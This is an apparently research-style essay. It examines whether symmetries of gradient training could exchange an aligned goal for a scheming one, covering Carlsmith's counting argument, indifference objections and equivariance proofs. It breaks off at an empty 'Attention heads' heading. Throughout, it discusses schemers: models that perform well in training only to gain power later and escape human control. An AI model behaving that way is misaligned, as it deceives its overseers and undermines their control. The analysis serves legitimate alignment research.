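# Symmetries of gradient training, and whether any could exchange an aligned goal for a scheming one

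## Why does symmetry matter to the argument that training produces schemers?

A neural network is a mathematical formula with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer combines an input, such as a sentence or an image, with the weights to produce an output. The network's function is its complete input-output behaviour, including its outputs on inputs that never come up in training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. (Where developers score behaviour with a reward instead, high reward corresponds to low loss.) The standard method is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With *w* for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η*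 for the step size, one step replaces *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*).

Developers choose the starting weights at random. The initialization is the distribution these weights are drawn from, often a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and it fixes one particular draw. Two runs with the same data and loss but different seeds will generally end with different weights, and often with different functions. The probability of a given training outcome is therefore roughly the share of seeds that would lead to it.

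Two networks can both have low training loss and still behave very differently on new inputs. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for mistakes on examples held back from the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same data also reached perfect training accuracy, and scored 98.5% on new examples.

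The worry about scheming concerns the same kind of gap, but in motives. An aligned model behaves well in training because it has the goal its developers intended, while a schemer does so to gain power later for some other goal. Both can earn the same reward on every training example, but they behave differently on other inputs, especially those that offer a real chance to escape human control.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

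The fullest statement of the case for expecting schemers is *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023). Carlsmith asks which goals would lead a model to perform well in training if it understands how its developers are training it and pursues its goals coherently. Suppose the developers reward it for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. A model that collects coins because it values them needs the rather specific goal of getting coins within the episode. A model that cares only about the reward also needs a specific goal. So does a model whose goal is slightly wrong, because that goal must track the coins closely or the reward will fall.

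A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so long as it reaches beyond the episode and power would help with it. Carlsmith gives the examples of a model that values paperclips over all time, one that values staples over all time, and one that values happiness over all time. Each has a reason to collect coins now, if good behaviour in training is a good route to power afterwards. In that sense more schemers than non-schemers fit the training signal. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. (The comparison is with non-schemers in general, some of whom are misaligned in other ways. Aligned models are a narrower class still.)

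Carlsmith calls the direct step from "more schemers fit" to "training probably selects a schemer" the strict counting argument, and has doubts about it. The most natural reading of the step assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to land on each individual model that earns high reward. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect what training finds. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is only weak evidence about where he ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Selection by gradient descent can also outweigh a large difference in numbers. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio invented for illustration, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the goals still in play. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may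 take more than a million.

Carlsmith finds the "hazy" version of the counting argument more compelling, while calling it unprincipled and informal. On this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong story about why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters, since Carlsmith would not give the same weight to a model that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, which is one peculiar goal among many. But this version does not treat the share of goals that lead to scheming as the probability of scheming. The report's overall estimate is a chance of about 25% that a coherently goal-directed model, somewhat better than human-level and trained by ordinary methods on long real-world tasks, would be performing well in substantial part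 as a way of seeking power. Carlsmith describes this figure as a number from the gut. Much of the rest of the case also relies on there being many ways to be a schemer. For instance, the claim that schemers can have simpler goals depends on their having so many goals to choose from.

### The indifference objection

The strict argument relies on an old rule of probability called the principle of indifference, which says that if you have no reason to expect one alternative rather than another, you should give them equal probabilities. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and immediately added that it may lead to contradictions. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's simplest case. If you know nothing about the colour of a book's cover, it is either red or not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, and the three probabilities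 already add up to 3/2.

Belrose and Pope object that the result of counting schemers depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and that the principle of indifference gives no rule for dividing them. If one lists models by the content of their goals, with separate entries for paperclips, staples and happiness, schemers fill nearly the whole list. If one lists them by motive, as aligned, reward-seeking or scheming, schemers make up a third. If the only categories are schemer and non-schemer, they make up half.

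Always using the finest division available would not solve this problem, Norton argues, because many subjects have no finest division. Colours, for example, form a continuous range that can be measured by wavelength or by frequency. Light from 400 to 500 nanometres and light from 600 to 700 nanometres cover equal ranges of wavelength, but in frequency the first covers 150 terahertz and the second about 70. Spreading probability evenly over wavelength therefore contradicts spreading it evenly over frequency. Goals look at least as bad. Valuing paperclips could count as one goal, or as one for each alloy and each century. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure (a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals) instead of a literal count. Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay replied in the comments that goals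 should be weighted by simplicity. That may well be right, but then the argument depends on the weights, and someone has to show that training follows them.

Belrose and Pope also parody the counting argument with the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is 19,999^99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions do very badly on the remaining pairs. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect a trained network to do very badly too, but networks do learn to add.

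The fact that training finds networks that generalize is strong evidence against the assumption that training picks evenly among all the functions that fit the data. It is weaker evidence against the hazy argument, because a competent schemer also generalizes. A schemer can do sums as well as any aligned model, so we can't yet infer a network's motive from its ability to generalize.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of May 2026, likens the goals of future AI systems to a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the rim, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. The post argues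 that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies the sampling process. A commenter objected that friendly goals would have a tiny share of the space under almost any way of setting it up. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. The author added that, of all the DNA sequences that would build an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author allowed that counts give some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how training really works.

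### When equal probabilities are justified

Yet nobody doubts that a fair die shows a two with probability 1/6. Belrose and Pope say this is because people build dice to behave that way. That seems right, and a few mathematical terms can make it exact.

A symmetry is a reversible transformation that leaves some stated thing unchanged. A quarter turn of a square table moves every leg but leaves the table's outline unchanged. A group is a collection of reversible transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in a row. The possible rearrangements of a pack of cards form a group, because one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement, and each can be undone by another. The orbit of an object is everything that the transformations of a group can turn it into. The orbit of a horse on the outer ring of a carousel is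 that whole ring, because turning the carousel can bring the horse to any place on it but never to the inner ring. Something is invariant under a transformation if the transformation doesn't change it, as the total of a shopping bill is invariant under reordering the items. A process is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. For example, if you turn a page upside down on the glass of a photocopier, the copy comes out upside down.

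Suppose the thrower gives the die an extra quarter turn just before letting go. Because the die is a uniform cube, it follows the same path through the air and comes to rest in the same place, with its numbers rearranged exactly as they were at the start. So the tumble is equivariant. If the thrower has shaken the die well, the extra turn doesn't change how probable each starting position is, so the distribution of starts is invariant. The distribution of results must then be invariant too: any face has the same probability as any face that a rotation can bring into its place. The cube's 24 rotations can bring any face into the place of any other, so all six faces lie in one orbit and each has probability 1/6.

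Both conditions are needed. A lead weight under one face violates the first, and a cheat can violate the second by sliding the die out of the hand with the six on top. Norton mentions both when describing dice as perfect cubes that people roll with vigour.

The same reasoning rules out treating "two" and "not two" as equally likely. As *What makes a probability question well defined part II* points out, swapping the faces of a die leaves the problem unchanged, which is why each face gets a probability of 1/6. But no reversible transformation of the faces could exchange the single face marked two with the other five. A matchbox also has six faces, but its rotations only exchange opposite ones. The top and bottom are equally likely to land upward, and so are the two ends, but symmetry doesn't determine how likely the top is compared with an end. Giving each face a probability of 1/6 just because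 there are six of them would be a mistake.

Could symmetry also rescue cases where we know nothing about the mechanism? The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought it often could. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, starts from a rule about knowledge: in two problems where we know the same things, we must assign the same probabilities. Bertrand's puzzle does not mention the size of the circle or where it lies. If the puzzle has an answer at all, then, the answer must be invariant when the circle shrinks, grows or shifts a little. Jaynes imagines long straws falling on the circle and asks for the probability density *f*(*r*) of a chord's midpoint at distance *r* from the centre of a circle of radius *R*. Invariance under changes of size leaves only densities of the form

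*f*(*r*) = *q* *r*^(*q*−2) / (2π*R*^*q*),

with *q* any positive number. That already rules out picking endpoints on the rim, which gives a density of a different form. Picking midpoints evenly over the area corresponds to *q* = 2, and picking distances from the centre evenly corresponds to *q* = 1. Invariance under small shifts holds only for *q* = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses agreed with the predicted spread of chord lengths.

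Jaynes acknowledged that not knowing which of two events will happen does not make them equally frequent, and that a precise enough machine could toss straws to give any distribution. The prediction holds for anyone whose aim is poor compared with the size of the circle, because they lack the skill to produce one pattern on one circle and a different pattern on the circle next to it. The result therefore depends on how the chords are chosen, not on what the puzzle leaves unspecified. Someone who chose each chord by spinning a pointer twice, to mark two points on the rim, would get 1/3.

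*Inferring probabilities from symmetries* (Strevens, 1998) accepts that people correctly infer probabilities from symmetries, but rejects the principle of indifference, and with it any appeal to ignorance, as the explanation. Strevens, a philosopher of science, holds that these inferences are sound when they rest on symmetries in the mechanism that produces the outcomes, and that experience of such mechanisms justifies them. *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability* (North, 2010) also explains their success empirically. *Probability and Symmetry* (Bartha and Johns, 2001) is more sympathetic to the principle of indifference, but it justifies equal probabilities only relative to a given class of symmetries, so one still has to specify that class.

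Strevens's version is the one to use for training, because we know the mechanism. Developers choose the data, the loss, the network's architecture (the layout of the formula) and the initialization, and gradient descent is an explicit rule. Drawing the starting weights corresponds to shaking the die, and gradient descent to the tumble. If some transformation left all of these ingredients unchanged, it would also leave the distribution of trained functions unchanged, for much the same reason as with the die. This could give the strict counting argument a reason for equal probabilities that does not depend on how anyone lists the goals, which it currently lacks. But a transformation that only exchanged the paperclip schemer with the staple schemer would make those two equally likely and leave the odds between schemers and aligned models as open as the odds between the top of the matchbox and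 its end. The question is therefore whether training has a symmetry that turns an aligned outcome into a scheming one.

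## What exactly does training inherit from data, loss, architecture and initialization?

Training runs can be paired in the same way that the argument for a fair die pairs each throw with one that starts a quarter turn further round. Suppose one run trains a network on photographs, and another trains it on the same photographs turned upside down. If the second run starts from suitably rearranged weights, then at every step its network gives the same output for each upside-down photograph as the first network gives for the upright one. If the initialization is also equally likely to produce the original and the rearranged weights, then training on upside-down photographs produces the same distribution of functions as training on upright ones, except that the inputs to each function are turned upside down.

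*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) builds on a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng to prove a general version of this result, for use in proving lower bounds on how many examples a network needs. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) gives a short proof by pairing runs, and the proof below uses the same method.

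### The theorem and its proof

Write *f*(*x*; *w*) for the output of a network with weights *w* on the input *x*. A training set is a list of inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, where the label is the answer the network should give. Let *g* be a reversible transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation. The transformed training set contains *gx*₁, …, *gx*ₙ with the same labels as before. The theorem assumes gradient descent and three other things:

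1. Some orthogonal transformation *M* of the weights matches *g*, meaning that *f*(*gx*; *Mw*) = *f*(*x*; *w*) for every input *x* and all weights *w*. (A transformation is orthogonal if it is linear and preserves all lengths, as rotations and reflections do.)
2. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, or *M* does not change whatever else it contains.
3. The initialization is invariant under *M*, so the starting weights are as likely to fall in any given region as in the region to which *M* moves it.

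In a fully connected network, where every unit of the first layer receives every input number, *M* is easy to find. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *W*. If *g* rotates the input, replacing *W* with *Wg*⁻¹ cancels the rotation, because (*Wg*⁻¹)(*gx*) = *Wx*. The later layers then receive the same numbers as before, so *M* doesn't need to change their weights.

The theorem is that transforming the training data transforms the distribution of learned functions in the same way. More exactly, let *F* be the random function that training produces from the original data, and *F*′ the one it produces from the transformed data. Then the function that sends *x* to *F*′(*gx*) has the same distribution as *F*.

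For the proof, call the loss on the original data *L* and the loss on the transformed data *L*′. A network with weights *Mw* gives *gxᵢ* the same output as a network with weights *w* gives *xᵢ*, and the labels are the same. So the losses match:

*L*′(*Mw*) = *L*(*w*) for all *w*.

If one pictures the loss as a landscape over the space of weights, the transformed data give the same landscape after the move *M*, and the downhill direction ought to turn with it. To check this, differentiate both sides with respect to *w*. The chain rule gives *M*ᵀ∇*L*′(*Mw*) = ∇*L*(*w*), where *M*ᵀ is the transpose of *M*, with rows and columns exchanged. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, so

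∇*L*′(*Mw*) = *M*∇*L*(*w*).

Now take one step of gradient descent on the transformed data, starting from *Mw*:

*Mw* − *η*∇*L*′(*Mw*) = *Mw* − *ηM*∇*L*(*w*) = *M*(*w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)).

The right-hand side is *M* applied to the result of the original step. So if the transformed run's weights are *M* times the original run's weights before a step, they still are after it. If we choose the starting weights so that this holds at the beginning, then by induction it holds after every step.

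So if the original run ends at weights *v*, its partner ends at *Mv*, and *f*(*gx*; *Mv*) = *f*(*x*; *v*) for every input, including inputs that never appeared in training. Every run on the original data has such a partner on the transformed data, and the third assumption makes a run and its partner equally likely, which completes the proof.

The corollary could supply equal probabilities. If *g* also leaves the training set unchanged, apart from the order of the examples, then both runs in each pair train on the same data. If some share of the starting weights leads to a function *h*, an equal share leads to its transformed version, which gives *gx* the output that *h* gives *x*. (With continuous weights, any single function usually has probability zero, so the corollary applies to sets of functions or to probability densities.) *Boosting Data-Driven Mirror Descent with Randomization, Equivariance,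 and Acceleration* (Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) proves the central step of this case in a general form: if an orthogonal transformation of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, then transforming the weights and taking a gradient step gives the same result in either order.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà point out that equivariant training is different from an equivariant network. A trained fully connected network may well give quite different outputs for a photograph and its upside-down copy. The theorem compares networks trained on different data, and the corollary compares different networks trained on the same data.

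### A worked example with two weights

In linear regression with two weights, the output is *f*(*x*; *w*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose the training set is a single example, the input (2, 1) with label 3, and training starts from the weights (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The output is 2, so the error is −1. The gradient is the error times the input, (−2, −1), and one step moves the weights to (1.2, 0.1). The output is now 2.5. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1.4, 0.2), which give exactly 3.

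If we rotate the data by about 53 degrees, which sends (*a*, *b*) to (0.6*a* − 0.8*b*, 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*), the input becomes (0.4, 2.2) and the matching start is (0.6, 0.8). The output is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, as before, so the error is again −1 and the gradient is (−0.4, −2.2). One step leads to (0.64, 1.02), which is (1.2, 0.1) rotated. The run approaches (0.68, 1.24), which is (1.4, 0.2) rotated. The two trained networks also give the same outputs on matching new inputs. For example, the original gives 0.2 for the input (0, 1), and the rotated one gives 0.2 for that input's rotation, (−0.8, 0.6).

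The two starts are equally likely if each weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a density proportional to exp(−(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)/2*σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of each curve. This density depends only on the distance from (0, 0), and (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are both at distance 1.

The corollary requires a transformation that leaves the training set unchanged. Reflection in the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1) does this because it keeps (2, 1) fixed. It sends (*a*, *b*) to (0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*), so it moves the start (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). From there, training on the original example leads to (1, 1), the mirror image of (1.4, 0.2). Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but for the new input (0, 1), the solution (1.4, 0.2) gives 0.2 and (1, 1) gives 1. The two solutions are equally likely because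 every start that leads to one has an equally probable mirror image that leads to the other.

### One run and many seeds

All the weights that fit this example lie on the line 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 3. The reflection fixes only one point on this line, (1.2, 0.6), which is halfway between (1.4, 0.2) and (1, 1). A run from a random start has a negligible chance of ending exactly there. So nearly every run produces a function that lacks the symmetry of its training set, even though the distribution of final weights over seeds is symmetric about (1.2, 0.6).

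*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves this for a wide range of real architectures. The symmetries can form any compact group, including any finite group and the rotations in any number of dimensions. If the architecture and the initialization respect the group, and training uses randomly transformed copies of the examples, then the average output over all seeds is exactly equivariant at every moment of training. An earlier proof by Gerken and Kessel covered only infinitely wide networks. The paper illustrates this with a cloud of points, each representing one network's weights. The cloud starts symmetric about a horizontal axis. Training moves the points, and most never lie on the axis, but the cloud stays symmetric.

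A developer who trains one model gets one point from such a cloud. The theorem fixes the relative odds of that point and its mirror image, but the model itself can still be very lopsided. One lopsided model is therefore not evidence against a symmetry of training. To test for such a symmetry, an experimenter would have to train many models from different seeds and compare how often each outcome appears.

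### How each ingredient can fail

The theorem puts no condition on the data, but the corollary does. Adding a second example to the regression, the input (0, 1) with label 0.2, breaks the data's symmetry, because the reflection would move this input to (0.8, −0.6), which is not in the training set. Only the weights (1.4, 0.2) fit both examples, so the rival solution (1, 1), which was equally likely before, now has no chance. Abbe and Boix-Adserà warn that real data are typically not invariant under a group of transformations, and they leave approximately invariant data as an open problem. Developers can create an exact symmetry by augmentation, for example by adding every quarter turn of every image to the training set, but they have to choose to do so.

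The loss has to satisfy *L*′(*Mw*) = *L*(*w*). If a transformation changes only the inputs, this holds automatically for a loss that only compares outputs with labels. However, developers often add a penalty for large weights, and *M* can change the penalty. The sum of squared weights is 2 both for (1.4, 0.2) and for its rotation (0.68, 1.24), so the rotation preserves this penalty. The sum of absolute values is 1.6 for one and 1.92 for the other, so with that penalty the paired runs stop matching. The proof also covers transformations that change outputs as well as inputs, provided that the matching weights transform the output in the right way and the loss stays the same when output and label change together. For example, exchanging "spam" and "genuine" throughout a mail filter's outputs and labels keeps the loss the same only if it penalizes both kinds of mistake equally. The symmetry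 fails if the developer penalizes losing a genuine message ten times as heavily as letting spam through.

The architecture must be able to represent the transformed function. Suppose a network ignores its second input, so that *f* = *w*₁*x*₁. Rotating this function gives one that uses both inputs, and no value of *w*₁ can produce it. A more realistic example is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across an image. If a quarter turn leaves the filter's shape unchanged, *M* can turn each filter. If the shape is lopsided, the turned filter would need weights in cells where the architecture has none. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* proves for one such filter that no choice of matching transformations in the intermediate layers fixes this.

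Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, show how symmetries disappear as an architecture becomes more specialized. Stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected network, with initial weights drawn from a bell curve, is equivariant under all rotations and reflections of the inputs. In a locally connected network, each first-layer unit receives only a small patch of the input, here two neighbouring numbers. They prove that training this network is equivariant under swapping the two numbers within any patch. A convolutional network uses the same weights for every patch, which removes even these separate swaps, because changing the weights to undo a swap in one patch would disturb all the others. Training a convolutional network can still be equivariant under shifting the image, Abbe and Boix-Adserà note, if the filter wraps around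 at the edges. They also note that training a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is equivariant under reordering the words if the network has no positional embeddings, the numbers that mark where each word stands. Most language models get information about word order, so this result does not apply to them directly.

Initialization gives partners equal odds. Suppose each of the two regression weights starts at a random point between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The weights can then start at (0.9, 0.9), but the 53-degree rotation moves that point to (−0.18, 1.26), which is outside the allowed range. The square of possible starts looks the same after a quarter turn or after exchanging the two weights, so the initialization keeps those symmetries. This is why Wang and Wu's result about swaps applies to uniform starts, which are common in practice, while the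 result about rotations does not. When developers fine-tune a model, the starting weights are whatever the previous stage of training produced. The corollary can then use a symmetry of the new data only if the earlier training respected that symmetry too.

Proposition 2.5 of Abbe and Boix-Adserà gives conditions under which gradient descent, including the version that uses random examples at each step, is equivariant under every reordering of the input numbers. The first layer must be fully connected, and the input must enter the network only through that layer. The first-layer weights must start as independent draws from one distribution, independently of all the other weights. The rest of the network can have any form. If the distribution is also symmetric about zero, training is equivariant under flipping the signs of any inputs as well. If it is a bell curve centred on zero, training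 is equivariant under all rotations. The proof also allows for bell-curve noise added at each step and a cap on the length of the gradient, because rotations change neither.

### Which training methods keep which symmetries

The proof used gradient descent at only one point, where the step had to turn with the weights. An optimizer is any rule for turning gradients into steps, and other optimizers may fail there. Li and colleagues list which choices work for a fully connected network:

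| Transformation of the inputs | Optimizer | First-layer initialization | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips | AdaGrad, Adam | Symmetric about zero | Any ℓ*p* norm |
| Permutations (reorderings) | AdaGrad, Adam | Independent draws from one distribution | Any ℓ*p* norm |
| Rotations and reflections | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum | Independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero | ℓ2 norm |
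| All invertible linear maps | Newton's method | All zero | None |

The ℓ*p* norm raises the size of each weight to the power *p*, adds up the results and takes the *p*-th root, so ℓ2 is ordinary length. A training set-up has the symmetry in a given row only if its optimizer, initialization and penalty all preserve it. A set-up that is symmetric under a group of transformations is also symmetric under any smaller group it contains. For example, sign flips and permutations preserve length, so gradient descent with initial weights drawn from a bell curve is symmetric under them as well as under rotations. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, preserves these symmetries because the previous step has already been transformed in the same way.

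Newton's method also corrects for stretching. Suppose a network has one weight, and a change of units doubles every input. The matching weight is half as large, so each step should be half as large too. But the gradient with respect to the new weight is twice as large, so gradient descent takes a step four times too big. Newton's method divides the gradient by the second derivative of the loss, which is now four times larger, so its step is half as large, as required. However, the first layer must start at zero, because that is the only starting point that every stretch leaves unchanged.

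Adam is the important case, since developers train many large models with it or with close relatives. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step the gradient's size cancels out of this division, so every weight moves by essentially the full step size. In the regression example, Adam moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.1), and the output on the training example becomes 2.3. In the rotated run it moves them from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.9). Rotating (1.1, 0.1) gives (0.58, 0.94) instead, so the two runs no longer match after one step, and the rotated run's output is 2.26. With a quarter turn, the runs still match. The input becomes (−1, 2), the starting weights become (0, 1), and Adam moves them to (−0.1, 1.1), which gives 2.3 again.

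Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference between Adam and gradient descent to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry. Squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it generally gives a different result from rotating first. But reordering the entries only reorders their squares, and flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged. So Adam is still symmetric under signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip signs, but not under other rotations. Building on work by Villar and colleagues, Singh also gives an exact test for rules that use only the current gradient. If the gradient is written as a matrix *G*, a rotation *Q* turns it into *GQ*. Rotating the gradient always rotates the rule's step in the same way if and only if the step has the form *H*(*GG*ᵀ)*G*, where the matrix *H* depends only on *GG*ᵀ. The rotation cancels out of *GG*ᵀ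 because *QQ*ᵀ is the identity. Gradient descent passes the test, with *H* equal to the step size times the identity. No rule that applies a fixed nonlinear formula to each entry of *G* can pass.

Singh's rotations act between two weight matrices inside a network, but the same algebra applies to rotating the inputs, because that rotation also multiplies a weight matrix from the right. Gradient descent and momentum preserve this rotational symmetry, as do Muon and Shampoo, which adjust whole matrices of weights at once. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor break it. Adam preserves it if all the weights share one average of the squared gradient, a variant that Singh calls scalar-Adam.

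Several experiments show that losing rotation symmetry has practical effects. In a feedforward network, rotating the data amounts to rotating the weights, as *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) points out. In its linear classification task, adaptive methods such as Adam ended up with a boundary further from the ideal one than gradient descent's at almost all rotation angles, even small ones. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of the whole weight space, and that the damage grows with the number of weights the rotation mixes together. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) describes the same effect in a 125-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. Adam evidently benefits from the coordinates in which developers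 normally write the weights, so we can't assume that it is even approximately symmetric under rotation.

Language models still have some permutation symmetries. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are each a single unit in the model's vocabulary, and we swap them everywhere in the training text, in both the model's inputs and its prediction targets. Then *M* swaps the weights for these two words, and Adam respects the swap. If the weights for different words all start as independent draws from one distribution, training on the altered text gives the same distribution of models as before, with the two words swapped. The corollary doesn't apply, though, because the swap doesn't turn ordinary text about cats into ordinary text about dogs.

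### Random minibatches and rounding

In practice each step uses a small random selection of examples, called a minibatch, to save computation. The theorem still holds if paired runs use corresponding minibatches. When the original run uses examples 4, 17 and 30, its partner uses the transformed versions of the same examples, and the proof applies to each step as before. Li and colleagues allow for any randomness in the updates, and for updates that depend on the whole history of the run, provided the distribution of each update respects the joint transformation of data and weights.

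The corollary needs a slightly stronger assumption, which concerns the order of the examples. If *g* exchanges examples 1 and 2, it pairs each run where example 1 comes first with a run where example 2 comes first, so both orders must be equally likely. Random shuffling guarantees this. A fixed order, such as easy examples before hard ones, may not, even when the training set as a whole is symmetric.

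Rounding is a separate problem because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while computers keep only a limited number of digits. Flipping a sign is normally harmless, because the usual rounding rule treats positive and negative numbers alike. Reordering the inputs can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the last digit of the sum. This error is tiny compared with the gap of 0.04 that one step of Adam created between the partners in the regression example.

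However, small errors can grow over a long run. Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function, but with the weights inside each attention head (a part that combines information from different words) rotated in one copy. In other pairs, the copies initially differed only by a random disturbance of about one part in ten million. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated copies stayed as close together as the disturbed ones. Under Adam, the rotated copies separated at the first step by about ten thousand times as much as the disturbed copies, and by the end of training the matrices that determine the heads' attention were 56% apart. Muon respects the rotation, but its rotated copies still separated later in training, by about as much as its disturbed copies. So rounding may eventually break the pairing of individual runs even where the theorem applies. It probably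 affects the distribution over seeds less, because an error that tips some runs one way should tip a similar share of their partners the other way, unless the rounding favours one side. The proof does not establish this.

### Regularities without a symmetry

Li and colleagues call their conditions "natural and almost necessary", and the regression with two examples shows why the "almost" is needed. Only the weights (1.4, 0.2) fit those examples, and gradient descent with a small enough step size approaches them from any start. On rotated data, it approaches the rotated weights. After enough training, the result therefore rotates with the data even if the starting weights come from the square, which violates the third assumption. For networks in general, *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* leaves open whether an invariant initialization is necessary.

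Optimizers can also favour similar solutions without sharing a symmetry. Singh tested nine of them on recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 (one with a simple underlying structure) from too few measurements to determine it. In the main comparison, the four optimizers that respect rotations each recovered it better than any of the five others. But signum, a version of signSGD with momentum, lacks this symmetry and still recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank over a long enough schedule. A rule that Singh devised has the symmetry but did worse than Adam, with an error of 0.61 against Adam's 0.56 to 0.58.

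Equal probabilities can also arise without symmetry. Someone could make a coin just thick enough to land on its edge a third of the time, although no rotation or reflection exchanges the edge with a face. Similarly, aligned models and schemers could be equally likely even if training has no symmetry that exchanges them. Anyone who thinks so would need to show it from the details of how training works, just as the coin's maker would need to calculate the probabilities or estimate them by tossing the coin.

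## Which changes to the weights leave the function alone, and do they leave the goal alone?

The condition that matched transformed inputs with transformed weights also covers the case where *g* leaves every input as it is and only the weights change. It then becomes

*f*(*x*; *Mw*) = *f*(*x*; *w*) for every input *x* and all weights *w*.

The network gives the same output on every input before and after *M* is applied, so *M* is a function-preserving symmetry. Ordinary networks have enormous numbers of these symmetries, which hold for any training data. If one of them turned aligned models into schemers, the counting argument would have a symmetry that no choice of data could break.

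### Shuffling, flipping and rescaling neurons

A network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁*σ*(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *a*ₕ*σ*(*w*ₕ·*x* + *b*ₕ).

Each term is the contribution of one hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies the input numbers by its incoming weights *w*ⱼ, sums the results, and adds a constant *b*ⱼ, the bias, which training also adjusts. It then applies a fixed curve *σ*, the activation function, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight *a*ⱼ. The number of neurons, *h*, is the width of the layer.

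Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change the function, because a sum is the same in any order. A layer of *h* neurons has *h*! = *h* × (*h* − 1) × … × 1 orders, and if no two neurons are identical, each order is a different point in weight space. A layer of width 10 therefore has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. A network with two such layers has about 13 trillion, and for a single layer of width 100 the number has 158 digits.

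Other symmetries depend on the activation function. The S-shaped function tanh satisfies tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), so 5 tanh(2*x*) equals −5 tanh(−2*x*). Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all the weights into and out of it therefore leaves the output unchanged. Each neuron can flip independently, so a layer of *h* neurons has 2^*h* combinations of signs. Together with the reorderings, this gives a tanh layer of width 10 about 3.7 billion equivalent versions.

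The activation function ReLU, written *ρ*(*z*) = max(0, *z*), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so 3*ρ*(2*x* + 1) equals 1.5*ρ*(4*x* + 2) for every *x*. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weight by *c* therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Because *c* can vary continuously, the equivalent networks form unbroken curves rather than separate points. A negative *c* doesn't work, because *ρ*(−*z*) is not −*ρ*(*z*).

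*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects these rules and several others. Batch normalization, for example, standardizes a layer's signals across a minibatch, so rescaling the weights before it requires no compensating change elsewhere. If two layers have no activation function between them, any invertible matrix followed by its inverse can be inserted there. A larger network inherits the symmetries of its parts, so the rules for two neighbouring layers apply throughout a deep network.

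### Attention heads

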